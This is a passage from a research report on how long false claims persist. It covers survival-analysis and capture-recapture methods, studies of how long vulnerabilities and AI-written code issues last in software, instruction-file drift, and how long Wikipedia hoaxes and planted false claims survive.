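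Suppose that in the first month maintainers correct 30 of 100 errors, and 20 others disappear when their pages are deleted. In the second month, maintainers correct 15 of the remaining 50, and 10 more disappear with their pages. After two months, 45% of the errors have been corrected, 30% have been deleted, and 25% remain. Treating the deletions as censored would give a Kaplan-Meier survival of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and suggest that maintainers had corrected 51%. That figure includes corrections that the deleted errors might have received if their pages had survived.

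The distortion can be larger, as in a study of transplant patients cited by Alligon and colleagues, where treating deaths as censored put the five-year probability of relapse at 0.515 instead of the correct 0.316. The right measure is the cumulative incidence, the share of all errors that have ended in a particular way by a given age. In agent memory, automatic deletion of unused notes should likewise not be treated as censoring.

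A simple measure of recurrence is the number of times corrected claims return, divided by the total time they were at risk of returning. For example, six returns over 300 claim-months is a rate of 0.02 per claim-month.

### Planting errors

The methods so far apply to errors that someone has identified. One way to estimate the rest is to extend the curve of past corrections into the future. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) identified 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Curves fitted to the timing of these fixes projected 5,200 to 5,900 fixes within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. The ten-year range is wider because 18 months of data provide little information about the distant future. The method also leaves out bugs that maintainers would never fix.

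A researcher can avoid this limit by planting known false claims in a store. The start date of each claim is then certain, and the list includes claims that nobody ever finds, so the survival curve for planted claims needs no correction for truncation.

Planted errors can also help estimate the number of natural errors. Suppose a researcher plants 50 errors, and an audit finds 30 of them, or 60%, along with 90 natural errors. If the audit found natural errors at the same rate, there were 90 / 0.60 = 150 of them, and it missed 60. With only 50 planted errors, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 120 to 195.

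The estimate depends on natural errors being as easy to find as planted ones. If the audit found only 30% of the natural errors, there were 300 of them. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on hardware designs, found that tests with real defects revealed failures that tests with artificial bugs missed, and it recommends using real defects where possible. A researcher could therefore plant errors that someone had previously corrected in the store. Even these may be too easy to find, because someone has found them before.

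Testing many different errors matters more than repeating the test on each one. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran AI code reviews three times on each of eight planted defects. A review with two passes found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and a review with one pass in 14 of 24, a significant difference (p = 0.017) if all the runs are independent. But the two reviews differed on only five of the eight defects, always in favor of two passes. If the reviews were equally good, all five differences would favor the same review with probability 0.0625, so the result was not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

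### Comparing two independent audits

Capture-recapture estimates the number of unfound errors without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to any search that two people carry out separately. If audit A finds a errors, audit B finds b, and m errors appear in both lists, the estimated total is:

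N ≈ a × b / m

Suppose audit A finds 60 errors, audit B finds 50, and both find 30 of the same errors. B found half of the errors A found, which suggests that it finds about half of all errors, so the total is about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the audits found 80 different errors, so they missed about 20. The auditors must list each error they find, because the overlap can't be calculated from the totals alone.

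The simple formula gives no indication of its own precision. Assuming in advance that every total is equally likely, Webster and Kemp derive an exact average for the number missed:

(a − m + 1) × (b − m + 1) / (m − 2)

In the example this gives 23, with a standard deviation of 9. Small overlaps give much less certain results. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two AI reviewers of the same code reported 15 and 6 issues, with 4 in common. The simple formula estimates that they missed between 5 and 6 issues, but the exact average is 18 with a standard deviation of 25, so the data barely constrain the number missed.

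False alarms inflate the estimate, because two auditors seldom raise the same one. If 10 of A's finds and 10 of B's were false alarms that the other did not report, the corrected estimate in the first example would be 50 × 40 / 30 = 67 instead of 100. Somebody has to verify every find and check which ones both auditors reported before applying the formula.

A more serious problem is that both auditors may miss the same errors. Suppose the store in the first example has another 100 errors about decisions made in meetings, which neither auditor can check against the code. The auditors would still find 60 and 50 errors, with 30 in common, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total is 200. The estimate is also too low when some errors are harder to find than others. If each auditor finds 90% of 50 easy errors and 10% of 50 hard ones, each finds 50, about 41 of which the other also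 finds, and the estimate is 61 instead of 100. If the auditors look for different things, they find few of the same errors and the estimate is too high.

AI auditors are likely to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, especially if both were accurate or had features in common. Those models are now old and were answering questions, not auditing a store, but more recent evidence from bug finding also suggests shared blind spots. Paina and colleagues found that repeated audits by one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the bugs that maintainers fixed, even among bugs of the same type. An estimate of total errors based on the overlap between two such audits would be far too low.

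*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports evidence against shared blind spots, because models from several companies found nearly all of five planted defects. But the models missed too few defects for a useful comparison of their misses, so a test for shared blind spots needs errors that are harder to find.

Planted errors can show whether two auditors are independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a similar check for doctors and AI models, using 1,000 invented cases. Only the doctor is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the doctor's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5%, or 0.7%, of cases, about half the 1.5% in the example. With planted errors, the researcher would compare the share that both auditors missed with the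 product of their separate miss rates.

If two audits are not possible, records of readers running into errors can help. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) divides the number of defects that have been met exactly once by the total number of encounters. The result estimates the chance that the next encounter will be with a defect nobody has met before, and on average it is slightly too high. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 0.293 and the true value was 0.277. This method estimates how often readers will meet unknown errors, not how many there are, and it works only if readers notice the errors they meet.

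### What a report of dwell time should state

Charniga and colleagues recommend publishing estimates both with and without the adjustment for truncation, along with the data and code. For false claims in a store, a report should also state:

- what counts as one error, and the rules for dating its start, detection and end
- how errors entered the study: from the day they became false, from a snapshot, from a list of corrections, or by planting
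- the number of errors and of separate repositories, wikis or memories, and how many errors were still standing when observation ended
- how often the researchers checked the store, and whether errors were entering at a steady or growing rate
- survival at several fixed ages, and the median if the curve reaches one, with intervals that allow for clustering
- detection lag and repair lag separately, where both are known
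- the share of errors that ended in correction, deletion or omission, and the rate of recurrence
- the estimated number of unfound errors, with evidence that planted errors resembled natural ones or that the auditors were independent

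## How long errors last in code written by people and by agents

People have written software under version control for decades, so there is a long, dated record of its errors. Some of the best-documented errors are vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker could exploit. For example, a program may copy a message into memory without checking its length, because the programmer wrongly assumed that every message would fit. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists known vulnerabilities, and some entries link to the commit that fixed the problem.

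### Security flaws in code written by people

The fix gives the end date, but the start date is harder to find. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated it without identifying the exact commit that introduced each flaw. Their program runs git blame on the lines that a fix removed and on the lines next to those it added, so it can also date fixes that only add a missing check. It then averages the dates of the commits it finds:

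estimated start = Σ bᵢdᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here dᵢ is the date of commit i, and bᵢ is the number of times git blame led to it. If git blame leads three times to a commit from day 100 and once to a commit from day 500, the estimated start is day 200.

In a test on 1,171 flaws whose origins were known, the method overestimated their average lifetime of 1,248 days by 117 days. An older method, which uses the most recent commit, underestimated it by 347 days. Estimates for single flaws were poor, with a standard deviation of 932 days, but errors in opposite directions largely cancel in an average. For an average over 100 flaws, the margin of error is about 176 days.

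They then applied the method to 11 open-source projects, written mainly in C and C++, and used known dates where they had them.

| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg (audio and video) | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel (operating system) | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| QEMU (computer emulator) | 1,744 | 1,554 |
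| Wireshark (network analysis) | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| Apache httpd (web server) | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP (programming language) | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| tcpdump (network analysis) | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| All flaws together | 1,501 | 1,078 |

These lifetimes run from the first faulty commit to the last fixing commit, so they include detection lag, repair lag, and any time in between when the flaw was absent. One Linux flaw entered the code in 2015 and disappeared about a year later, when a developer tidied the surrounding code without recognizing a security problem. A new feature brought the flaw back six months later, and developers fixed it within a month. The study counts the whole period as one lifetime, partly because many users run older versions that receive only critical fixes, and nobody had marked the accidental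 fix as critical.

An exponential curve with a mean of 1,501 days fits the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, a range that covers 98% of the flaws. The curve implies that an unfixed flaw has about a 22% chance of being fixed in the next year, however old it is. However, the curve describes only flaws that developers eventually fixed. If other flaws are never found, the yearly chance of a fix across all flaws is lower and falls as they age.

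The average age of flaws when they were fixed rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that developers were introducing flaws at least as fast as they fixed them while the code grew older. They doubt the more optimistic explanation that developers now introduce fewer flaws and are working through a backlog of old ones, because that would have changed the shape of the distribution of ages, which stayed exponential.

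Better detection can also raise the average lifetime. Fuzzing tools feed a program many unusual inputs to make it fail, and open-source projects adopted them widely from around 2016. The researchers expected the average lifetime of memory-related flaws in Linux to rise at first, as the tools found old flaws, and then to fall, but they saw neither change. New fuzzing methods kept finding old flaws, including two in Linux's USB drivers that had lasted about 5,000 days. A team that judges its checks by the average age of the errors it fixes could therefore think the checks are getting worse when they are improving.

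Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, the three projects with the most data, the average lifetimes of different types of flaw did not differ significantly. Across all projects, the averages ranged from 1,346 to 1,761 days depending on the type, because some types are more common in projects where every kind of flaw lasts longer.

*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, by Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, covers 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 GitHub projects. Half lasted at least 511 days, during which the code went through nine changes. This is less than half the 1,078-day median in the 11 projects, but the samples differ. The GitHub projects use many programming languages and average only about three listed vulnerabilities each. The start dates are also uncertain. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the commits their program had identified as introducing a vulnerability,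 they agreed with 68% of them.

Both studies leave out unfixed flaws, so typical lifetimes are probably longer than they report. Recent data also suggest that old bugs take years to clear. In the 20 projects that Paina and colleagues studied, fewer than half of the fixes projected for the five years after January 2025 came in the first 18 months.

### Issues in code written with AI assistants

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked errors in code written by AI assistants. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories. Each commit's records named an assistant (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin). They ran static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on the files before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to the assistant if it appeared only afterward and on a changed line. They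 found 484,366 such issues. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of their repository.

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Each row of this table is a different group of issues, and the researchers checked every group once, on the same date. The table is therefore not a survival curve, which follows the same errors as they age and can only fall or stay level. The share still present rises from 21.3% to 28.2% between the first two rows, so the groups must differ in something besides age. They come from different months, and the mix of assistants, repositories and tasks probably changed between them.

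If the groups were otherwise alike, a flat pattern would mean that developers remove most issues within weeks and rarely touch the rest. If the groups differ, the pattern could hide a real decline with age. For example, the older issues might come from projects that clean up their code less often, so more of them remain. Dating each removal and drawing a Kaplan-Meier curve within each group would help separate these explanations.

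Labeling errors also flatten the pattern. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand and found that their program had correctly labeled 84.8% as present or gone. Their figures imply that it missed 9 of the 48 issues still present and wrongly reported 6 of the 51 gone issues as present. At that second rate, about 12% of old issues would seem to survive even if developers had removed them all. Correcting the overall 22.7% for both kinds of mistake lowers it to about 16%. This correction is rough because the sample is small and may not be typical. The program labeled 45% of the sample as still present, twice the share in the full data.

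Other problems have the opposite effect. When someone deletes or entirely rewrites a file, the study counts its issues as resolved, even if nobody noticed them. In this report's terms, many of these resolutions would be deletions or silent omissions.

Code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong, account for 89.3% of the issues, so most of the issues are not false claims. A typical code smell is an unused variable. Another 4.7% are security issues, some of which would become dangerous only after a later change. The remaining 6.0% are correctness issues, which can make a program fail. Most of these are references to names that don't exist. The table by age combines all three types, so it gives no separate figure for correctness issues. About 14% of the issues the researchers checked by hand were false alarms.

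Dwell times vary widely from case to case. In Stirling-PDF, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it. In Firecrawl, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, which would make the program fail whenever that code ran, and the maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In December 2024, Devin also wrote a web request with no time limit, which could leave a program waiting forever, and it was still there when the researchers checked in 2026.

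The 22.7% does not show that developers fix agents' errors faster than people's. At the constant hazard that fits the vulnerabilities in the 11 older projects, developers would fix only about 17% of flaws within nine months. But an automatic checker can detect every issue in Liu and colleagues' data, while such checks miss many vulnerabilities for years. The researchers did not include a human comparison group because they could not be sure which commits were purely human, since developers often use AI without leaving a trace.

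### How long lines of agent code last

Other researchers have compared agents with people by tracking lines of code instead of errors. They record when a developer or agent first changes or deletes each line, whatever the reason. Much of this work responds to a report by GitClear, a company that analyzes code repositories, that as AI assistants spread, more code was being revised within two weeks of being written.

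Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines changed about as soon as people's but received corrective maintenance, such as bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that agents' lines changed later than people's in the same repositories, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. They gave equal weight to each pull request, which is a set of changes that a project's maintainers can accept, or merge, as a unit. When they gave equal weight to each line instead, the difference was not significant.

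In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to find out why such studies disagree. The data cover 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories between late December 2024 and July 2025. The agents of that period were much weaker than today's. The researchers followed the lines until the end of 2025. They separated Devin, to which developers hand over whole tasks, from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which work under closer human supervision. They then varied nine measurement choices on which earlier studies had differed. In the table, a hazard ratio above 1 means that agents' lines changed sooner than people's, except in the row on defect fixes.

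| Choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Whether to follow a line by its number or by its content through moves and renames | Devin's hazard ratio is 0.99 by number and 1.29 by content, on a sample of lines |
| Whether to keep third-party and automatically generated files | Devin's ratio is 0.39 with them and 0.90 without |
| What to count | Devin's ratio is 0.90 per line, 1.19 per pull request and 1.56 per block of lines |
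| What counts as a change | For supervised agents within repositories, the ratio is 0.81 for any edit and 0.72 for edits to the code's structure |
| How to decide why a line changed | For defect fixes, the ratio for all agents is 0.68 with keyword rules and 1.37 with language models |
| Whether to compare code across all repositories or only within each one | Devin's ratio is 0.90 across and 1.06 within |
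| How to calculate uncertainty | Devin's code changes significantly sooner in 15 of 22 analyses, or in 3 |
| How long to follow the code | Devin's ratio is 0.90 if every line has at least five months of follow-up and 1.70 if every line has at least eight |
| How to identify who made a change | People made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code, or 83.7% if a commit that credits an agent as co-author counts as the agent's |

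Tracking lines by their content is more accurate than tracking them by line number. In a hand-checked sample, content tracking was right 98.7% of the time, but only 35.9% of the changes that line-number tracking reported were real, because that method often counts a moved line as changed. Including generated files also distorts the results, because a project may rebuild such a file and replace all its lines at once. Almost all the lines in generated files were in human pull requests, most of them in a single file, and they made human code seem to change far more often than it did.

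Lines, pull requests and blocks are all legitimate units to count, but Devin's results vary a lot depending on the unit. One pull request contains 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers changed only 4.8% of the lines in it, so it dominates the results when every line counts equally. It was also too recent to have eight months of data, which explains much of the effect of longer follow-up.

The researchers ran 88 analyses, 44 for each group of agents, combining different choices about tracking, files, units, types of change and comparison. They call this set of analyses a specification curve, and they repeated it with three ways of calculating uncertainty. Each cell in the next table gives the number of analyses in which agents' code lasted significantly longer than human code, did not differ significantly, or changed significantly sooner.

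| Code and comparison | Lines treated as independent | Clustered by pull request | Clustered by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 20 / 1 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

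The last column is the most trustworthy, because lines in one repository often change together. The direction of the difference is stable for supervised agents, whose code lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses and changed sooner in only one, which used the unreliable line-number tracking. Shuffling the labels that marked code as human or agent rarely produced as many "longer" results (p = 0.008), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. The size of the difference is less certain, and Copilot accounts for most of it. Within repositories, Copilot was the only agent whose code differed significantly from people's, with a hazard ratio of 0.65.

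Across repositories, whether Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code depends on how uncertainty is calculated. It did in 15 of 22 analyses that treated lines as independent, but in only 3 when errors were clustered by repository, and shuffled labels often produced as many significant results. Within repositories, no analysis found a difference, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and people's. With that few, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more, so Devin's code may still last considerably longer or shorter than human code.

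Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five published studies to their data: those by Xia and Miller, Popescu and colleagues, Kraishan, Sawada and colleagues, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

| Study | Original result | Result on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Agents' lines change about as soon as people's but receive more defect fixes | No overall difference; the result for defect fixes depends on how the purpose of a change is classified |
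| Popescu and colleagues | People's lines last longer than those of every agent studied | True of Claude Code and Devin but not of Codex or Copilot; within repositories, only Copilot differs, and its lines last longer |
| Kraishan | Code from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor changes less than human code | True of Copilot only; no agent differs after accounting for repositories |
| Sawada and colleagues | People do about 83% of the maintenance on agents' files | People do 88.2% |
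| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agents' pull requests need more follow-up fixes, mostly made by the same agent | Not comparable, because the new data count every change, not only verified fixes |

The re-runs are approximations, but they suggest that some of the disagreement comes from the methods rather than the agents. Projects also differ greatly. In one repository, 17.2% of supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93.2% of people's. In another, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%. Xia and Miller found that nearly all the variation in their results came from differences between projects. Across projects, each increase of 10 percentage points in unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more effort spent maintaining agents' code.

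### What line lifetimes can and cannot show about errors

How long a line survives does not measure how long an error lasts, because most lines are correct and developers also change correct lines to add features or tidy the code. After adjusting for classification mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about one in four commits that changed the tracked lines fixed a defect, both for lines written by agents and for lines written by people. A long-lived line may be correct or contain an error that nobody has noticed.

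Counting only defect fixes doesn't solve the problem, because the rate of fixes depends on two things:

fixes per line = share of lines with an uncorrected error × hazard of those errors

Equal rates of fixes per line don't show that errors have equal dwell times. Suppose 4% of people's lines contain an error and developers fix 10% of those errors each month, so they fix 0.4% of people's lines. If 8% of agents' lines contain an error and developers fix 5% of those errors each month, they also fix 0.4% of agents' lines, but the agents' errors last twice as long.

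For the same reason, the higher rate of corrective maintenance in Xia and Miller's study could mean that agents make more errors or that developers find them sooner. Xia and Miller also found that agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses, which favors the first explanation, but neither finding measures dwell time.

Line lifetimes are still a useful baseline, because they show how fast errors would disappear if nobody looked for them. In Rahman and colleagues' data, later commits changed 20.1% of the lines written by supervised agents, 21.5% of those written by Devin and 25.0% of those written by people over at least five months. If lines with errors were no more likely to be edited than other lines, only about a fifth to a quarter of them would have been changed in that time, and some of those edits would have left the error in place. A knowledge store's checks achieve little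 if its errors disappear no faster than its other lines.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average vulnerability in human-written code was younger when fixed than the average line in the same project. They took this as evidence that searching for flaws shortens their lives. The comparison is imperfect because it compares the lifetimes of fixed flaws with the ages of lines still in place, and a snapshot of existing code over-represents long-lived lines. Following vulnerable and ordinary lines from the same starting dates would be a fairer test.

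The data also show that people still did most of the maintenance on agents' code in 2025. When an agent changed agent-written code, the code was almost always its own. Devin typically changed its own code within three days, but not necessarily to correct it. In a sample of 20 commits in which Devin changed its own code, 14 continued the original work, for example by finishing a feature or doing the next in a series of similar tasks.

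### Outdated comments and instruction files

Comments and instruction files make claims about code in plain language, so they are closer than code itself to the false claims this report is about. Earlier research cited by Ghimire and Damian found that comments lag behind the code they describe and that most projects contain outdated references to code at some point, but neither finding gives a dwell time.

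Ghimire and Damian do provide dates for instruction files. They estimate that 2.2% of the 41,090 file and folder references they checked were wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, the introductory files written mainly for people. Maintainers corrected most of the references that became outdated, usually in the commit that moved the file.

Rules about the structure of the code stayed broken much longer. The researchers tested 184 rules such as "code in this folder must not import code from that one". The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. Such a rule is an instruction, so strictly it is neither true nor false, but an agent that reads it may assume that the existing code follows it. The researchers suggest that many of these rules describe the structure a team wants rather than the one it has.

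The difference between references and rules may come from how easily people notice the problem. A developer who moves a folder knows its old name and can search for it. Breaking a rule about structure usually causes no failure. In most of these cases, the code was also older than the rule, so no later commit drew attention to the conflict.

Errors may last for months after they are detected. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the detected violations of a planned software structure had disappeared after four months. Architects often changed the plan instead of the code. Either change corrects the mismatch, but a study of dwell time should record which one occurred.

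Developers can edit an instruction file often and still leave it inaccurate. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had revised 67.0% of Claude Code instruction files in more than one commit, usually in short bursts. In a survey that Ghimire and Damian cite, developers said they mainly changed such rules after an AI made a mistake, usually by adding a new prohibition. Such edits can leave outdated lines elsewhere in the file.

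It can also be hard to trace an agent's mistake to the line in an instruction file that caused it. In experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents followed an outdated procedure in 55 of 80 runs. Across the 133 runs in which they followed either this procedure or the outdated test command described earlier, the agents mentioned the instruction file only twice before their first wrong step, and they never opened it, because Claude Code had loaded it automatically. A developer reading the record of such a run would see the wrong command but usually find nothing connecting it to the file.

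## How long hoaxes and planted errors last on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a closer comparison than code for stores of plain-language notes. No compiler or test suite checks its text, so a false claim usually stays until a person doubts it. Wikipedia's editors keep records of the hoaxes they find, and several people have planted false claims there to see how long the claims would last.

### How quickly editors catch hoax articles

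*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied more than 20,000 hoax articles that editors had caught on the English Wikipedia. Each was an entire article about something that doesn't exist, such as "Balboa Creole French", an invented language. The study leaves out false sentences in otherwise true articles because Wikipedia has no label for individual false facts.

Trusted editors check, or "patrol", 80% of new Wikipedia articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. If the patroller or a later reader suspects a hoax, they flag the article with a warning, and editors discuss it and decide whether to delete it. Kumar and colleagues measured how long hoaxes survived from patrol to flagging, which leaves out the part of the detection lag before patrol. Repair lag was usually short, as editors deleted 88% of the hoaxes within a day of flagging and 99% within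 a month.

| Time since patrol | Hoaxes not yet flagged | Remaining hoaxes flagged per day, since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | |
| 1 day | 8% | |
| 1 week | 6% | About 5% |
| 1 month | 4% | About 2% |
| 1 year | 1% | About 0.4% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the rounded percentages in the second, but the hazard clearly falls as hoaxes age. A new hoax had a 1% chance of lasting a year, but one that had survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. By contrast, the software vulnerabilities in the 11 older projects had about the same chance of being fixed each year, no matter how long they had existed.

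This pattern could have two causes. Patrollers remove the crude hoaxes first, which leaves the convincing ones. After patrol, discovery depends on whoever happens to read the page.

Readers were not very good at spotting hoaxes. Hoaxes that lasted longer collected more views before discovery, whereas the totals would have been about the same if every view had the same chance of exposing a hoax. Hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of only 3 views a day, but 375 hoaxes had more than 1,000 views in total and 24 had more than 10,000. Editors caught hoaxes on busier pages slightly sooner (the correlation between survival time and daily views was −0.23).

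### What separated successful hoaxes from failed ones

Kumar and colleagues called a hoax successful if it passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared the 301 successful hoaxes with equal numbers of failed hoaxes, which editors deleted during patrol, and of true articles. The true articles formed two groups: those that editors had wrongly flagged as hoaxes and those that they had not. All four groups had the same spread of creation dates.

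| | True articles | True but wrongly flagged | Successful hoaxes | Failed hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 81 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text | 58% | 81% | 71% | 92% |
| Median links to other articles | 12 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Share that another article mentioned before creation | About 60% | About 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Share whose author had registered within the past hour | About 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

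Failed hoaxes consisted almost entirely of plain text, with few links, images, references or other formatting, while successful ones looked much more like ordinary articles. The true articles that editors wrongly flagged had fewer links than the successful hoaxes, so patrollers seem to rely heavily on appearance.

Researchers tested whether people could recognize hoaxes, using 64 successful hoaxes and 64 true articles of similar appearance. Shown pairs with one of each, people had to choose the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoax was usually longer. A machine-learning classifier was right on 86% of the same pairs, but on just 47% when limited to the articles' appearance. The useful evidence was the author's editing history, earlier mentions of the subject, and whether the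 articles that the page linked to also linked to each other.

Hoaxers sometimes also fake evidence for a hoax by mentioning it in other Wikipedia articles before creating its own. Among successful hoaxes that were mentioned in another article before creation, 24% were first mentioned less than an hour before, compared with under 5% of true articles. Anonymous users added 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for true articles, and the researchers suspect that many of the anonymous users who mentioned hoaxes were the hoaxers.

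### Hoaxes missing from the data

All these figures cover only hoaxes that editors eventually caught. This is the right truncation described earlier, and it most affects the estimates for long-lived hoaxes. About 210 of the 21,218 hoaxes lasted more than a year. If Wikipedia also held 1,000 undetected hoaxes more than a year old, the share lasting over a year would rise from 1% to about 5.5%, while the share flagged within a day would fall only from 92% to 88%.

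Kumar and colleagues ran their classifier over Wikipedia's history and found hoaxes that editors had missed. One was an article about Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, which had stood for 6 years and 11 months. Another, about a supposed children's author named Maurice Foxell, had stood for 19 months. Editors confirmed that both were hoaxes and deleted them. A classifier trained on hoaxes that editors have caught may still miss other kinds.

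Enwebb's *The longest-running hoax* describes an article on *Mustelodon*, an invented prehistoric mammal, that someone created in November 2005, two years before patrolling began. In September 2008, an editor found no evidence that the animal had existed and proposed deleting the article, but another editor removed the proposal without giving a reason. The article stayed until August 2020, when it was 14 years and 9 months old, making it the longest-lived hoax documented up to then. Its detection lag was therefore less than three years and its repair lag almost twelve. It had only a couple of views a day. Editors also had to alert four other language editions that carried versions of the article. One of these, the Serbian edition, already had a note warning that the only known data came from English Wikipedia.

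### Experiments with planted claims

Planting claims avoids the truncation in the hoax data. In August 2004, Alexander Halavais, then an assistant professor at the State University of New York at Buffalo, put 13 errors into Wikipedia articles, according to a history of the site on English Gratis. One was that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York. Halavais expected such obscure errors to last for some time, but editors removed them all within three hours, as Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* reports.

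The philosopher P. D. Magnus ran a larger test in late 2007, reported in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). He added 36 false claims to articles about philosophers and waited 48 hours. *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists what happened to each claim. In that time, editors removed 15 and marked 3 others as needing a citation, which warns readers but leaves the claim in place. They did nothing about the other 18, including one that Karl Popper considered milking a cow the best preparation for philosophy. Magnus repeated the test fifteen years later and found "surprisingly similar results" (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, 2023).

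Gregory Kohs waited much longer. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, quotes his account of planting misinformation in 30 articles.

| Experiment | Planted | Observation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halavais, 2004 | 13 claims | 3 hours | Editors removed all of them |
| Magnus, 2007 | 36 claims | 48 hours | Editors removed 15 (42%) and flagged 3 |
| Magnus, 2023 | Repeat of the 2007 test | 48 hours | Editors removed more than a third |
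| Kohs, reported in 2015 | Misinformation in 30 articles | Months | 63% lasted weeks or months |

*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) gives the median response time in Magnus's first test as 2 hours and 15 minutes, but this excludes the claims that editors never touched. With all 36 claims included, the median is about 45 hours if a citation warning counts as the end of a claim. If only removal counts, the median is longer than 48 hours, because 58% of the claims were still there after that time.

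### Why the experiments disagree

After three hours, editors had removed all 13 of Halavais's errors but only 9 of Magnus's 36, so differences in how long the two men waited can't explain why Halavais's errors disappeared so much faster.

A more likely explanation is that editors could use one of Halavais's errors to find the others. Wikipedia lists every edit made from an account or internet address, so an editor who finds one false claim can look up the rest. In a letter published by Silicon Valley Watcher, a reader argued that the errors might have lasted far longer if Halavais had hidden his address. If finding one error led editors to all 13, the experiment produced only one independent measurement of detection time.

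Magnus tried to avoid this by spreading out his edits, but editors still removed 20% to 25% of the claims by checking his other edits, according to Anderson. Magnus's raw data show several runs of removals. One editor removed the claims about Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas within 45 minutes of their insertion, and another removed three more after about five hours. At least 9 of the 15 removals were part of such runs, so even Magnus's 42% probably overstates how often editors would find an isolated false claim.

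In Magnus's test, 58% of the claims remained after 48 hours, while in Kohs's, 63% lasted for weeks or months. The share of claims that survive can't rise over time, but the small samples could explain the difference, since the 95% intervals are about 42% to 73% for Magnus and 46% to 78% for Kohs. Both results are consistent with editors either removing a claim within hours or leaving it for a long time. In Magnus's 2007 data, 13 of the 15 removals came in the first six hours, and only one came after the eighth hour.

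A page's popularity had a mixed effect on how quickly errors were corrected. According to Anderson, corrections took about twice as long in Magnus's less prominent articles. But three of Kohs's errors were still uncorrected after a little over six weeks, even though they had more than 125,000 views between them, or roughly 1,000 a day each. One was the claim that inflammation hurts because the body releases rhyolite, a volcanic rock.

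Editors also removed claims without establishing that they were false. The editor who deleted a claim about Michel Foucault's paintings sent a standard warning about unsourced content, and the one who deleted a claim about Martin Heidegger's nickname called it trivial. A false claim with a convincing citation might have passed both checks.

Whole hoax articles are caught sooner than planted sentences. In Kumar and colleagues' data, 92% of hoax articles were flagged within a day of patrol. One reason for the difference is that every new article in the data went through patrol, while sentences added to old articles get no such dedicated check. Another is that the data include only hoaxes that somebody caught, while the planting experiments count every claim.

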